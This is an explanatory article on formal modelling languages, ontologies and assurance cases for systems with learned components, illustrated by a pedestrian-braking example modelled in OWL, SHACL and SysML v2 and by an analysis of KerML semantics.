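# Formal modelling languages for specifying the architecture and safety assurance of AI systems

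## What are system models, ontologies and assurance cases?

A formal modelling language is a graphical or textual notation for describing systems. Its designers fix its terms, the rules for combining them and the meanings of the combinations. Engineers have used SysML, a general-purpose language of this kind, to design buildings, cars, satellites and a thirty-metre telescope (Jansen, Pfeiffer and colleagues, *The Language of SysML v2 under the Magnifying Glass*). A system model is a description, in such a language, of a system's parts, their connections and the requirements they have to meet. An ontology and an assurance case often accompany it. An ontology sets out the kinds of thing in a subject and the relations between them. An assurance case is an argument, based on evidence, that a system has some property, such as safety.

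System models, ontologies and assurance cases can all describe systems that contain AI. But many engineers still describe their designs in ordinary prose and box-and-arrow diagrams, which leave some details unspecified, as an example shows.

### A braking system in prose and as a drawing

A design document for an automatic emergency braking system might contain this paragraph:

> The system senses the road ahead with a camera and a radar. A pedestrian detector reports whether the camera images show a pedestrian. The radar channel tracks objects in front of the car and calculates how soon the car would hit them. A monitor checks that the camera images are of a kind the detector can handle, and blocks the detector's report if they are not. When a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, the brake controller applies the brakes.

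The detector differs in kind from the radar channel. For the radar channel an engineer can write down the rule: time to collision is distance divided by closing speed, so a pedestrian 40 metres ahead of a car closing at 10 metres per second is four seconds away. Nobody writes the rule by which the detector tells a pedestrian from a traffic cone. Engineers choose the layout of a neural network, and training then adjusts its numerical parameters, the weights, until its outputs fit a collection of labelled images. A part whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data in this way is a learned component. (Machine-learning engineers call the trained network itself a "model", which invites confusion. A system model describes the detector as one part among others; the trained network *is* the detector.)

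SMIRK, an open-source demonstrator that runs in a driving simulator, is a real counterpart to the example. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built it and describe it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). It has a camera, a radar, a trained detector, a monitor that its developers call a safety cage, and a brake manager. Its operating domain, the conditions under which it has to work, is deliberately narrow: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

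A whiteboard drawing of the braking system has five boxes, labelled Camera, Pedestrian detector, Radar channel, Monitor and Brake controller. Arrows run from the camera to the detector and the monitor. The detector, the monitor and the radar channel each have an arrow to the brake controller. The drawing shows at a glance what connects to what, which the prose does not, but it doesn't define what an arrow means. The arrows leaving the camera presumably stand for a stream of images, and the one leaving the monitor for a veto. The one leaving the radar channel could stand for a number, or for an order of events in which the radar produces its output first and the camera side starts work only afterwards.

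That last ambiguity matters for safety. In SMIRK the radar comes first, and the software passes an image to the detector only once the radar logic computes a time to collision below four seconds, so the detector cannot catch a pedestrian whom the radar misses. Someone who read the arrows as two parallel channels would wrongly conclude that the camera could compensate for the radar. The prose paragraph doesn't resolve this ambiguity either, and it gives no number for "imminent".

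Neither version shows whether the list of parts is complete. The writer may have thought a speed sensor, or an off switch for the driver, too obvious to mention. Careful authors can leave ambiguities too. Borg and colleagues describe SMIRK's architecture with what they call a simple illustration "with limited embedded semantics", plus explanatory text. They count five parts in the pedestrian recognition component in one place, but elsewhere say that it consists of two machine-learned constituents. In their numbered account of the system's operation, an image goes out from a "Perception Orchestrator" and the verdict returns to a "Pedestrian Orchestrator", a name missing from the parts list. A human reader would guess, surely rightly, that these are the same thing, but a program that checks the design should not rely on such a guess.

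The third gap is that neither the five boxes nor the paragraph records why SMIRK has a monitor. The monitor exists to meet one requirement, that the system reject input unlike its training data, and the requirement exists because a car that brakes for no reason is dangerous. An engineer who removed the monitor to save computing time could not tell from the boxes or the paragraph which requirement the car no longer met.

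### Drawings, diagrams and models

*What is a Model?* (Friedenthal, Dori and Mordecai) defines a model as a representation of selected aspects of a domain that interests the modeller. A wooden mock-up of an aeroplane and the equations of its flight path both fit this definition. Systems engineers mostly use a third kind, logical models, which a computer stores as a structured collection of elements and relations.

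A modelling tool stores a monitor as an element with its type, its connections and the requirements it serves, whereas a drawing program stores only shapes, such as a rectangle containing the word "Monitor". In a modelling tool, a diagram is a view, meaning a selection of the stored elements laid out for some purpose. The textbook chapter *Viewing SysML Models with Diagrams* treats SysML's diagrams this way. The teaching slides *TD 1 SysML Catia Magic SoS* state that the model holds all the elements but is difficult to read, while a diagram shows only some of them.

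A diagram of a model can look identical to a drawing, but it changes when the model does. If an engineer renames the detector in the model, every diagram that includes it shows the new name, whereas with drawings someone has to find and correct each copy. A part's absence from a diagram is poor evidence that the system lacks it, since the engineer may have left it out of that view.

Drawings are still useful. Jansen and colleagues, who call informal descriptions "sketches", think they are valuable for working out and discussing a design but too incomplete for a program to turn into anything executable.

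### What a modelling language consists of

A modelling language needs a syntax and a semantics, and the syntax has two layers. The abstract syntax defines the constructs and the rules for combining them, for instance that a connection joins two ports (the points at which a part exchanges something with its surroundings) and never joins a port to a requirement. The concrete syntax supplies the symbols, so the monitor may appear as a labelled box or as the line `part monitor : Monitor;`. Friedenthal and colleagues compare this with English, which keeps its grammar whether it is written in letters or in Morse code. SysML v2, the current version of the language, offers both boxes and text. *Object Management Group Approves Final Adoption of the SysML V2 Specification* (2025), from the consortium that maintains the standard (OMG), describes the two as complementary representations of one underlying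 model.

Language designers define a language's abstract syntax in a metamodel, which sets out the kinds of element the language has and how they may relate. For example, a metamodel might include the rule "a connection has exactly two ends, and each end is a port". This rule applies to every model written in the language, whereas a statement about the camera in a particular car belongs in a model of that car.

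Semantics is the rule that determines which real or possible systems a model is true of. A model that specifies exactly one camera is true of every car with one camera, whatever its colour, and false of a car with two. Jansen and colleagues split the rule into a semantic domain, which contains the things that models in the language can be about, and a mapping from each piece of syntax to its meaning in that domain. Friedenthal and colleagues point out that without such a rule, a box or an arrow has no particular meaning. The rule may be a definition in ordinary language or a translation into mathematics. They give the example of a pendulum, whose position gets its meaning from the sine and cosine of an angle.

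A model can follow all the syntax rules of its language and still describe the system incorrectly. For example, a tool can confirm that a model of a car's braking system is well formed even though the car has a second camera that nobody added to the model.

### Ontologies

Philosophers use "ontology" to mean the study of what exists, but in information science an ontology is an explicit list of the kinds of thing in a subject and their relations, usually written in a logical notation. "Every pedestrian is a road user, every bollard is road furniture, and nothing is both a road user and road furniture" is a very small ontology. If a record classes one object as both a pedestrian and a bollard, a program called a reasoner can derive the contradiction from those three statements.

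Ontologies and metamodels both define a vocabulary, but a metamodel's terms name the elements of a description (part, port, connection), while an ontology's terms name things in the subject being described (pedestrian, bollard, road). Comparing an ontology with a language's metamodel can expose gaps in the language. In *Final Exam*, the slides of a doctoral defence, Rudder (2026) built an ontology from the 57 key terms of ISO 15288, the international standard for the life cycle of systems, and looked for equivalents in several modelling languages. UML, the Unified Modeling Language for software, lacked equivalents for nine terms, including "requirement" and "environment", while SysML v1.7 lacked them only for "project" and "service". The matching involves judgement, and Rudder says that a sound ontology needs review by several experts. Engineers who need a missing term must extend the language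 or use a comment, which a tool can store but not check.

### Model-based engineering and traceability

Model-based systems engineering uses a model as the main record of a design, from first concept to operation. The standard definition, from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) in 2007, is "the formalized application of modeling" to requirements, design, analysis, verification and validation. SEBoK's *Transitioning Systems Engineering to a Model-based Discipline*, an article in an online guide to the field, says the approach is meant to replace specifications spread over text documents, informal drawings and spreadsheets, which contradict one another and are hard to maintain. The article presents gains in quality and cost as potential benefits, which projects may or may not achieve in practice.

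One promised gain is traceability, meaning recorded links from requirements to design elements, tests and evidence. In the braking system, the requirement to reject unfamiliar images would be linked to the monitor, and the monitor to the test that exercises it. Such links can be recorded without a modelling language. Borg and colleagues use a table of requirements on the learned component and requirements on its data, with a cross wherever one supports the other. Their text lists twenty data requirements, but the table has nineteen columns, omitting the requirement that the data contain both positive and negative examples. The omission does little harm in a research demonstrator, but a program could have caught it if the links had been stored in a model with a rule that every data requirement must have a link.

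### Assurance cases

A system model describes a system, while an assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system has a specified property in a specified setting. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. An assurance case consists of a claim to be supported, evidence such as test results and inspection records, and an argument that explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim.

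SMIRK's top-level safety requirement is that the car brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. This claim is too broad to test directly, so the argument divides it by type of failure: missing a pedestrian, or braking for one who isn't there. Both can be fatal, but the driver can still brake when the system misses a pedestrian and has no chance to counteract unnecessary braking. Borg and colleagues then set numerical limits for narrower claims. For example, the detector may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and false positives per image may not exceed 0.1% within 80 metres. The evidence includes tests on images not used in training. The figures in them include a child and a construction worker, neither of which appears in the development data.

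Those numbers do not establish the original claim without an argument. A detector that misses 7% of pedestrians is not obviously safe enough for a car that must brake whenever a collision is imminent. This concern is partly addressed by a further requirement that, in 99% of runs of five consecutive images taken at ten per second, the detector miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. A single miss then delays detection by about a tenth of a second. Whether that delay is tolerable depends on speed and braking distance, which accuracy figures do not include. The setting matters as much, since all the results come from a simulator, and the developers state that SMIRK must never run in a real vehicle.

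Such cases grow quickly. AMLAS, a University of York procedure for assuring machine-learned components, calls for 34 separate items of documentation and evidence. Borg and colleagues followed it and report that even their minimal operating domain led to a large safety case.

### A short history

Systems engineers had diagram notations, such as entity-relationship diagrams (1976) and statecharts (1987), well before they had a common language. In the 1990s UML became the usual notation for software design, and from 2001 INCOSE and OMG worked on adapting it to systems that also include hardware and people. OMG (2025) dates SysML 1.0 to September 2007 and the last v1 release, 1.7, to June 2024. SysML v1 added diagrams for requirements and numerical constraints but never had a formal semantics. According to Jansen and colleagues, tool vendors filled the gaps in their own ways, which prevented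 companies from exchanging models. SysML v2 is a new design, incompatible with v1, and is built on a smaller kernel language, KerML, whose meaning OMG specifies in first-order logic. OMG approved v2 in mid-2025 and published it that September. It began certifying engineers in v2 in June 2026 (OMG, 2026). OMG's *Systems Modeling Language™ (SysML®)* predicts that v1 will stay in use for several more years. Safety cases developed separately, within safety engineering, and have their own notations, including the widely used Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). AMLAS supplies its argument patterns in GSN, so SMIRK's developers drew their architecture in one notation and their safety argument in another, and connected the two with letter codes in the text.

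## How does a modelling language limit what can be said about a system?

A modelling language can keep a fact out of a model in three ways. It may have no construct for the fact. It may have the necessary constructs but rules that forbid combining them. Or it may let engineers state the fact without requiring it, so a model without it is still well formed.

The braking system has examples of all three. UML has no term for a requirement, so an engineer using plain UML can include the monitor but can explain only in a comment that it is there to reject unfamiliar images. SysML has requirements, but its rules forbid connecting the camera's port to one. SysML does not require detectors to have monitors, so a model with a detector and no monitor breaks none of its rules.

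Tools reject a forbidden combination immediately, and an engineer who looks for a missing construct soon finds that the language lacks it. But engineers get no warning when they forget an optional fact, so optional facts are the most worrying of the three for safety.

Some of a modelling language's prohibitions are conventions, but others follow from what its terms mean. *Types and taxonomic structures in conceptual modeling* (Guizzardi, Fonseca and colleagues, 2021) revised and formalised OntoUML, a variant of UML's class diagrams that has many prohibitions of the second kind. In OntoUML, "Person" is a rigid type, because nobody can stop being a person without ceasing to exist. "Pedestrian" is anti-rigid, because any pedestrian can stop being one, for example by getting into a car. If an engineer drew Person as a subtype of Pedestrian, every person would be a pedestrian for as long as they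 existed, which contradicts the definition of an anti-rigid type. OntoUML therefore forbids this, but it allows Pedestrian to be a subtype of Person.

### Four mismatches between a language and its subject

The information-systems researchers Yair Wand and Ron Weber proposed finding such limits systematically by comparing each concept in an ontology of the subject with the constructs of the language. *An Ontological Analysis of Business Process Modeling and Execution* (2019) describes the four kinds of mismatch they looked for.

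A modelling language has a construct deficit when it has no construct for a particular concept. For example, an engineer using a language that offers only parts, ports and connections cannot record that the braking system only needs to work in clear daylight.

Construct overload occurs when one construct stands for several concepts. The arrow in the whiteboard drawing of the braking system is badly overloaded because it can mean a stream of images, a veto or an order of events.

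Construct redundancy occurs when a language has several constructs for the same concept. For example, if a language has both "sensor" and "input device", one engineer may enter the camera as a sensor while another enters the radar as an input device. A search for sensors then returns only the camera.

A modelling language has construct excess when one of its constructs corresponds to nothing in the subject being modelled. For example, a language designed for office software might have a "session" element. A car has no sessions, so one engineer might use the element for a whole journey and another for the few seconds the radar tracks a single object. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) describes the result as a lack of control over how people interpret the construct.

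Guizzardi inverted the mismatches to get four properties that a good language should have. *A Tensor-Based Formulation of Hetero-functional Graph Theory* (2021) defines a language as complete if every concept has at least one construct, and laconic if every concept has at most one. It also defines a language as sound if every construct stands for at least one concept, and lucid if every construct stands for at most one. A language with all four properties has a one-to-one correspondence between its constructs and the concepts of its subject.

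The deficits and overloads that an analysis finds depend, however, on the ontology the analyst picks. Wand and Weber used one based on the work of the philosopher Mario Bunge. *An Ontological Analysis of a Proposed Theory for Software Development* (2021) instead uses the Unified Foundational Ontology (UFO), which underlies OntoUML, because UFO covers processes more fully. *An ontological lens on attack trees* combines UFO with a second ontology, COVER, to analyse diagrams of how an attacker could reach a goal, and finds both deficits and overloads. Whether a language has a construct for a concept is a fact about the language, but calling its absence a deficit assumes that the concept belongs in the subject.

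### A detector without a monitor

Optional facts need a different remedy, because the language already has constructs for them. Engineers can add their own rule and have a program check it. The result depends on how the program treats facts missing from the model.

Suppose the company that builds the braking system adopts the rule "every learned component is guarded by a monitor". Its model lists the pedestrian detector as a learned component, and lists no monitor. In OWL, the Web Ontology Language, the rule and the model come to two statements:

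```
SubClassOf( LearnedComponent ObjectSomeValuesFrom( guardedBy Monitor ) )
ClassAssertion( LearnedComponent detector )
```

The first line means that each learned component has the relation `guardedBy` to at least one monitor. The second means that the detector is a learned component. A reasoner reports a contradiction only if the statements cannot all be true together. These can, because the detector could have a monitor that nobody has entered in the model. The reasoner therefore finds no contradiction and even derives that the detector has a monitor.

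An open-world reading treats whatever a model omits as unknown. *Semi-Automated Verification of Functional Safety Configurations* (Acker, 2025) traces this reading to OWL's origins on the web, where someone may always add more information later. *Hypernetwork Theory* (Charlesworth, 2025) gives the example of a model that lists a car's body, engine and gears but no wheels. Under an open-world reading, the car may still have wheels.

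A closed-world check treats whatever the model omits as false. Engineers can write one in SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, which works on the same data as OWL:

```
GuardShape a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetClass LearnedComponent ;
  sh:property [ sh:path guardedBy ;
                sh:qualifiedValueShape [ sh:class Monitor ] ;
                sh:qualifiedMinCount 1 ] .
```

(Both listings leave out the prefixes that a real file needs.) For each element that the model classes as a learned component, the checking program counts the linked monitors. The detector has none, so the program reports a violation and names the detector as its source.

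Dunbar, Hagedorn and colleagues tried this kind of check in *Use of Semantic Web Technologies to Enable System Level Verification* (2022), using data from a SysML model of a small computer system. They left one security score blank and put a malformed value in another field. SHACL found both faults and reported no errors after they repaired the model. Because they had planted the faults and written the rules to match, the test shows that the mechanism works but gives little evidence of how many unknown faults it would find in a real project.

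Neither reading is right for every purpose. In the first month of a project the monitor may not exist yet, and a closed-world check would raise a false alarm. Shortly before release, when the engineers believe the model is complete, they want the check to report a missing monitor. Even then, the check covers only the elements that somebody has classed as learned components, so it reports nothing if an engineer has entered the detector as ordinary software.

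Now suppose that somebody classes the detector as a monitor as well. A reasoner still finds no contradiction, because one thing can belong to two classes, as a driver can also be a parent. The mistake actually makes the rule easier to satisfy, since the detector could now guard itself. If the engineer records that it does, the SHACL check passes too. A contradiction appears only when the ontology includes a further statement:

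```
DisjointClasses( LearnedComponent Monitor )
```

This declares that nothing belongs to both classes, just as the pedestrian-and-bollard ontology did for road users and road furniture.

The company may have reason not to declare the two classes disjoint. In SMIRK, the open-source counterpart of the braking system, the monitor relies on an anomaly detector that is itself a trained network. With the disjointness statement, a reasoner would report a contradiction in an accurate model of SMIRK, but the engineers would have to work out which statement was wrong. Without it, the company's rule would also apply to the monitor, which would then need a monitor of its own.

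In OWL, two names can also refer to the same thing. If a rule allows each detector at most one monitor, and the model links a detector to both a "safety cage" and an "image checker" as monitors, the reasoner infers that these are the same thing unless someone has stated that they differ. This inference is sometimes correct, as with SMIRK's two "Orchestrators".

Acker ran into this kind of limit in practice while checking emergency stop buttons in a factory model. The rule language could derive new facts from recorded ones, but it could not use the absence of a recorded connection to derive that two things were disconnected. Acker therefore marked every pair as disconnected, used SHACL to flag the pairs that also had a connection, and corrected those by hand, a method Acker calls "a bit ugly". Acker also rewrote each safety requirement as a search for its violations.

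### How OML closes a model

Engineers can also derive a contradiction about the unguarded detector within OWL by adding the missing negative facts. If they state that no monitors exist, the contradiction follows because the rule requires the detector to be related to one.

This gets harder once the model contains a monitor for another component, such as a lane-keeping camera. If the engineers state that this is the only monitor, the reasoner infers that it must guard the detector as well. To prevent this, they must also state that the recorded `guardedBy` links are the only ones. A large model needs such statements for many classes and relations, and the engineers have to revise them whenever the design changes.

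Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory developed the Ontological Modeling Language (OML) to take over some of this work. The *Ontological Modeling Language Specification*, a draft from the time of SysML 1.4, describes OML as a thin layer of systems engineering vocabulary over OWL. Each OML module translates into if-then rules in a language called SWRL and an ontology in OWL 2 DL, a version of OWL restricted so that a reasoner can in principle always reach an answer. A rule for the braking system might be that if a component sends its output to a monitor, that monitor guards the component. The reasoner can then add the `guardedBy` link itself.

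In OML the author marks each vocabulary as open or closed. An open vocabulary describes the structures a system could have, such as a car with several detectors. A closed one describes a particular structure, which the draft does by restricting each concept to a single individual. A concept without its individual, or a missing required link, then makes the model unsatisfiable, meaning that no system could fit it. In the words of the draft, "unsatisfiability precisely indicates missing essential information". If the engineers haven't supplied a monitor for the detector, the reasoner therefore reports the omission, whereas an open-world reasoner would conclude that the detector must have a monitor somewhere.

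OML also allows only engineers to add named elements, such as a monitor. The reasoner can add links between existing elements, but if it derives that a monitor exists, it cannot create a named element for it, so the monitor does not appear in the parts list.

The draft also treats SysML's block definition diagrams, which show kinds of part, as open-world descriptions of possible systems. It treats internal block diagrams, which show how the parts of one system connect, as closed-world. Charlesworth, however, says that UML and SysML are closed-world by default. The draft's distinction seems closer to how engineers use the diagrams, but SysML v1 has no formal semantics, so neither reading is official.

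OML's main drawback is that engineers have to build specialised models for it. Dunbar and colleagues point this out, and prefer to attach ontology terms to elements of ordinary SysML models.

### What each language treats as basic

OML has no built-in terms for components such as monitors or brakes, so engineers define them. Other languages have more built-in assumptions about what systems consist of, and each represents the same detector differently.

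| Language | Basic terms | The detector and its monitor |
|---|---|---|
| SysML | Parts, ports, connections, requirements | Two connected parts, with a requirement linked to the monitor |
| Lifecycle Modeling Language (LML) | Everyday nouns such as Asset, Action, Cost and Decision, joined by verbs | Two assets, each of which performs an action |
| Object-Process Methodology (OPM) | Objects, and processes that create, consume or change them | A process that turns images into a report, and another that changes the report's state to "blocked" |
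| AADL (Architecture Analysis and Design Language) | Running software (processes, threads) and the hardware that runs it (processors, memory, buses) | Two threads on a processor, each with a period and a deadline |
| OntoUML | Kinds of thing, and the roles and phases that things pass through | A component, and a component in the role of monitor |
| OML | Concepts and relations that the engineers define | Whatever the project's vocabulary provides |

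The choice of modelling language affects which questions engineers can easily use a model to answer. If the camera takes ten images a second, AADL represents the detector as a thread with a period of 100 milliseconds, and a tool can calculate whether the processor will finish each image before the next arrives. LML has a class for costs, and verbs that link costs to actions, so it suits working out what the monitor adds to the budget. OPM gives processes the same status as objects, which makes it natural to ask what happens to an image between the camera and the brake.

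OntoUML's terms help with the disjointness problem. A component is a monitor because of its relation to something it watches, so "monitor" is a role. "Learned component" describes how a part came to behave as it does, regardless of what it is connected to. A trained network can play the role of monitor, so an engineer who had classified the two terms this way would have had good reason not to declare them disjoint.

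### Rudder's comparison of seven languages

Rudder's slides on the key terms of ISO 15288 come from a larger study of seven languages, Rudder's dissertation *Using an Ontology and Metamodels to Evaluate Systems Engineering* (2026). The dissertation applies the Wand and Weber approach but uses an international standard instead of a philosophical ontology.

Rudder first made each of the standard's 57 terms an OWL class and arranged the classes according to their definitions. For example, the standard defines an acquirer as a stakeholder who acquires something, so Acquirer became a subclass of Stakeholder. A reasoner found the ontology consistent, but this was a weak test because Rudder stored the definitions as annotations, which reasoners ignore, leaving few logical statements that could conflict.

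Rudder next built a metamodel of each language in a single modelling tool. The seven languages were UML, SysML v1.7, SysML v2.0, LML, a language for enterprise architecture (UAFML), a reference model for small satellites (CSRM) and the Comprehensive Systems Design Language (CSDL). Rudder then compared definitions and marked a term in a language as equivalent to a term in the standard where their definitions matched. A term without a match is a gap. Rudder excluded CSRM at this stage because it is specific to spacecraft, so the results cover six languages.

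SysML v2.0 has no equivalent for "environment" or "project". UAFML supplies "project" and "service", which SysML v1.7 lacks, so UML, SysML v1.7 and UAFML together cover all 57 terms. LML and CSDL have "significant gaps", according to Rudder.

LML also appears to have redundancy. It has only 24 classes but 172 verbs to relate them, eight of which join Decision and Asset: "enabled by", "made by", "responded by", "result of", and the inverse of each. Rudder recommends keeping one verb and its inverse. But a decision that an asset makes differs from one that it only enables, and using a single verb for both would be overload. Whether LML has too many verbs depends on how finely its users need to distinguish between relationships.

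The gaps are less decisive than they look, because Rudder counted the terms built into a language and did not test what engineers could construct from them. For example, SysML v2.0 has no built-in term "Environment", but an engineer can define a part with that name and include roads and daylight in it. Rudder also left out SysML v2.0's textual notation and compared only one of the language's two families of elements, the usages, without the definitions they draw on.

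A high score is even less informative about how well a language can describe systems with learned components. Many of the 57 terms, such as "supplier", "audit" and "agreement", concern running projects. The full list includes "safety" and "risk" but not "hazard", "evidence" or "training data". A language could match all 57 terms and still give engineers no standard way to record the data a detector was trained on.

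### Does restriction help engineers or hinder them?

The argument for strict languages is that they expose mistakes. A prose description can omit a monitor without breaking any rule, and an informal drawing can show a detector guarding itself without looking wrong. Formal rules let programs find such faults, and programs have also found contradictions in the metamodel of SysML v2 itself. Guizzardi and colleagues also cite an experiment with 100 participants in two countries, in which people produced better models with OntoUML than with extended entity-relationship modelling, an older and less restrictive language, and needed no additional effort. Guizzardi is one of OntoUML's creators, so an independent replication would be useful.

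Engineers under time pressure may record what a modelling language makes easy and leave out the rest. For instance, an engineer who finds no construct for how uncertain a detector is may enter the detector without recording that uncertainty. Later readers will see a well-formed model and have no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

OntoUML's original rules let engineers assign roles and phases only to independent objects, such as people and cars. An engineer could say that a person is in the phase "senior citizen", but not that somebody's employment is in the phase "tenured", because an employment depends on the people and organisations it connects. The same rule would have stopped an engineer from recording that the guarding relation between a monitor and a detector is "suspended" during maintenance. Guizzardi and colleagues found that users in many fields had independently broken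 the rule on purpose, in the same way and for the same reason. The language's designers eventually concluded that the users were right, and OntoUML 2 lets engineers assign roles and phases to dependent things as well.

Engineers sometimes break a modelling language's rules to record something the language can't express. The evidence for this comes from models in which the language's designers could see the broken rules. If an engineer followed the rules and left the information out, the model wouldn't show the omission, so nobody knows how many engineers did this.

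Extension mechanisms let engineers add what a language lacks while staying within its rules. In UML and SysML v1, they do this with a profile, a set of new labels for existing constructs. A company could define a label "learned component" for blocks, with a field for the training data. SysML itself began as a profile of UML. SysML v2 relies more on libraries, in which engineers define new kinds of element in the language itself and share them between projects. Engineers can also attach metadata to any element. A tag that names the detector's training data makes that information searchable, but on its own it doesn't change which systems the model is true of.

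Extensions work well for missing constructs but less well for optional facts. Once the library has a type for learned components, engineers still have to use it, and someone has to write the rule that each learned component needs a monitor. Extensions can also bring back the other mismatches. Rudder warns that projects which extend a profile without defining the new terms are more likely to misunderstand one another. CSRM, the satellite model, extends SysML v1. Its specification calls for engineers to use CSRM's own copies of SysML's classes because tools have trouble with the originals, which leaves two constructs for one concept.

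Combining several libraries causes similar trouble. Acker considered building the factory model from existing ontologies, as an earlier project had done with parts of five, but decided against it. If several ontologies define their own `hasPart` relation and the model mixes them, even a search for all the parts of one machine becomes unreliable.

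## What does a SysML v2 model mean in formal terms?

A company that checks its models with OWL or SHACL adds rules from outside the modelling language. SysML v2 also has a formal semantics of its own, which OMG defines through the smaller language KerML. In SysML v2 text, part of the braking system looks like this:

```
package Braking {
    private import ScalarValues::*;

    part def Monitor;
    part def Detector {
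        ref part guardedBy[0..1] : Monitor;
    }

    part def BrakingSystem {
        part detector[1] : Detector;
        part monitor[1] : Monitor;
        bind detector.guardedBy = monitor;

        attribute distance : Real;
        attribute closingSpeed : Real;
        attribute imminent : Boolean;
        attribute braking : Boolean;
        assert constraint {
            imminent == (distance < 2.0 * closingSpeed)
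        }
    }

    requirement brakeInTime {
        doc /* The car brakes whenever a collision is imminent. */
        subject system : BrakingSystem;
        require constraint { system.imminent implies system.braking }
    }
}
```

A definition describes a kind of thing, and a usage describes the role something of that kind plays in a particular context. `part def Monitor` is a definition. `part monitor[1] : Monitor` is a usage, and it means every braking system has exactly one thing in the role of monitor. A car with a front camera and a rear camera would need one definition, `Camera`, and two usages. The keyword `ref` marks something the detector refers to but does not contain, and the `bind` line makes the detector's guard the same thing as the system's monitor.

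The constraint defines a collision as imminent when it is less than two seconds away, a threshold missing from the prose paragraph and chosen for this example. It multiplies the closing speed by two instead of dividing the distance by the speed, which would cause a division by zero for a stationary car.

An engineer who declares a requirement does not claim that any system meets it, so the listing is true even of a car that never brakes. To claim that a prototype meets it, the engineer would add two lines, `part prototype : BrakingSystem;` and `satisfy brakeInTime by prototype;`. The model would then be false if the prototype failed to brake, but the added lines are not evidence that it will brake.

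Another weakness of the listing is that `Real` is a plain number without a unit, so no syntax check would catch a speed entered in the wrong unit. If someone enters a closing speed of 70 km/h as 70 instead of 19.4 metres per second, the model classifies a collision as imminent at 140 metres instead of 39. SysML v2 includes a library of quantities and units that engineers can use to prevent this error.

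### From keywords to logic

OMG's *Kernel Modeling Language (KerML)* (2023), the first beta version of the specification, divides KerML into three layers. The root layer contains what a tool needs to store and name the elements of a model, and has no meaning in terms of the system being modelled. The core layer contains types, which are either classifiers (kinds of thing) or features (relations between things), and OMG defines the meaning of this layer mathematically. The kernel layer adds more familiar constructs, such as structures, behaviours and connectors.

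OMG defines the kernel constructs through the Semantic Library, a collection of models written in KerML itself. For example, every structure must specialise the library's `Object`, and every behaviour must specialise `Performance`. The library's statements about `Object` therefore hold for every structure in an engineer's model.

SysML v2 is built on these layers. sim4edu's *Chapter 7. Introduction*, part of an online book on KerML, explains that SysML's definitions are classifiers and its usages are features. The line `part def Monitor;` therefore implies that `Monitor` specialises SysML's library type `Part`, and through it KerML's `Object`, `Occurrence` and finally `Anything`. The engineer doesn't write these relationships, but a tool may insert them. If a model still breaks one of the language's rules after that, it has no defined meaning.

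According to OMG, this design lets modellers read the library in the language they already know, and the small mathematical core should lead modellers and tool builders to interpret a model in the same way. When OMG invited proposals for SysML v2 in 2017, it asked for a formal semantics that users could extend. Ed Seidewitz, who co-led the team that wrote the specifications, said in an OMG announcement that the result offers "a new level of expressivity and precision".

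### The detector and its monitor as sets

The mathematics of the core layer uses the standard method of formal logic, which links each term of a model to a set and then restricts which sets are allowed. For example, consider a world with two detectors, d1 and d2, and one monitor, m1. The monitor guards d1, while d2 is on a test bench with no monitor.

An interpretation of a KerML model has four ingredients:

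- The universe contains everything the model could be about. In this case it contains d1, d2 and m1.
- The marking set contains labels, such as p1 and p2, some of which may come before others.
- The set of sequences contains every single thing, such as (d1), and every chain of things with a marking between neighbours, such as (d1, p1, m1).
- The interpretation function assigns a set of these sequences to each classifier and feature. This set is the extension of the classifier or feature.

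Taking only the definitions of `Monitor` and `Detector`, and leaving the library aside, the extensions are:

| Element of the model | Extension |
|---|---|
| `Detector` | (d1), (d2) |
| `guardedBy` | (d1, p1, m1) |
| `Monitor` | (m1), (d1, p1, m1) |

The last row lists a fact about what guards d1 among the monitors. This looks wrong, but it follows from the KerML designers' choice to make a feature specialise its type. `guardedBy` has the type `Monitor`, so it specialises `Monitor`. Under the rules of the core layer, if a type *s* specialises a type *g*, every sequence in the extension of *s* is also in the extension of *g*. The sequence (d1, p1, m1) is therefore in the extensions of both `guardedBy` and `Monitor`.

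Under another rule, if a classifier's extension contains a sequence, it must also contain the last thing in that sequence on its own. Since `Monitor` contains (d1, p1, m1), it must also contain (m1). If somebody records a camera, c1, as the detector's guard, the same two rules put (c1) in `Monitor`, so the camera would have to be a monitor. If the model also declares cameras and monitors disjoint, no interpretation can satisfy all the rules, so the model cannot be true of any possible system.

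The number in brackets restricts the extension further. `guardedBy[0..1]` allows d1 to have one monitor and d2 to have none, but it excludes a world in which two monitors guard d1. To exclude unguarded detectors, an engineer would write `[1]`. However, the rule for these numbers in the 2023 draft covers only positive integers. Read literally, it does not apply to a detector with zero monitors, so d2 would pass even with `[1]`. This is presumably a slip, because engineers write `[1]` to mean exactly one.

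The rules do not exclude things that the model leaves out, so in this respect KerML gives models an open-world reading. For example, `part monitor[1] : Monitor` allows only one thing in the role of `monitor`, but the model would still be true of a car with another monitor in a different role. An engineer who wants to rule out further monitors has to state that in the model.

The markings matter for lists, though they may seem pointless when each detector has at most one monitor. For example, a detector might report "pedestrian" for two images in a row and "no pedestrian" for the next. Without markings, the two positive reports would be the same pair, (d1, true), and the model would lose one. With markings, the three reports are (d1, p1, true), (d1, p2, true) and (d1, p3, false), and the order of p1, p2 and p3 records which came first. SMIRK's limit on misses within five consecutive images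 concerns this kind of list.

Longer sequences let a feature have its own features. For example, one monitor might guard two detectors and apply a stricter threshold to one of them. The threshold then belongs to the relationship between the monitor and that detector, rather than to either one. An engineer can write it inside the usage `guardedBy`, and its value appears at the end of a sequence such as (d1, p1, m1, p2, 0.9). According to an explanation reposted by coderapp, one reason for letting features specialise their types is that engineers can add detail to a part where they use it, without writing a new definition each time.

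### Objects and behaviours as histories

KerML uses the term "occurrence" for anything that happens over time. It treats a car as an occurrence, just like an act of braking, whereas most programmers think of a car as an object that persists while its speed and position change. An occurrence has time slices, which cover part of its duration, and snapshots, which have no duration.

Suppose the car is 25 metres from a pedestrian and closing at 10 metres per second. It would cover only 20 metres in two seconds, so `imminent` is false in this snapshot. One second later the distance is 15 metres and `imminent` is true. In KerML the car is its whole history, and the two values of `imminent` belong to different snapshots of it. KerML also distinguishes variable features, such as a distance, from constant ones, such as a serial number.

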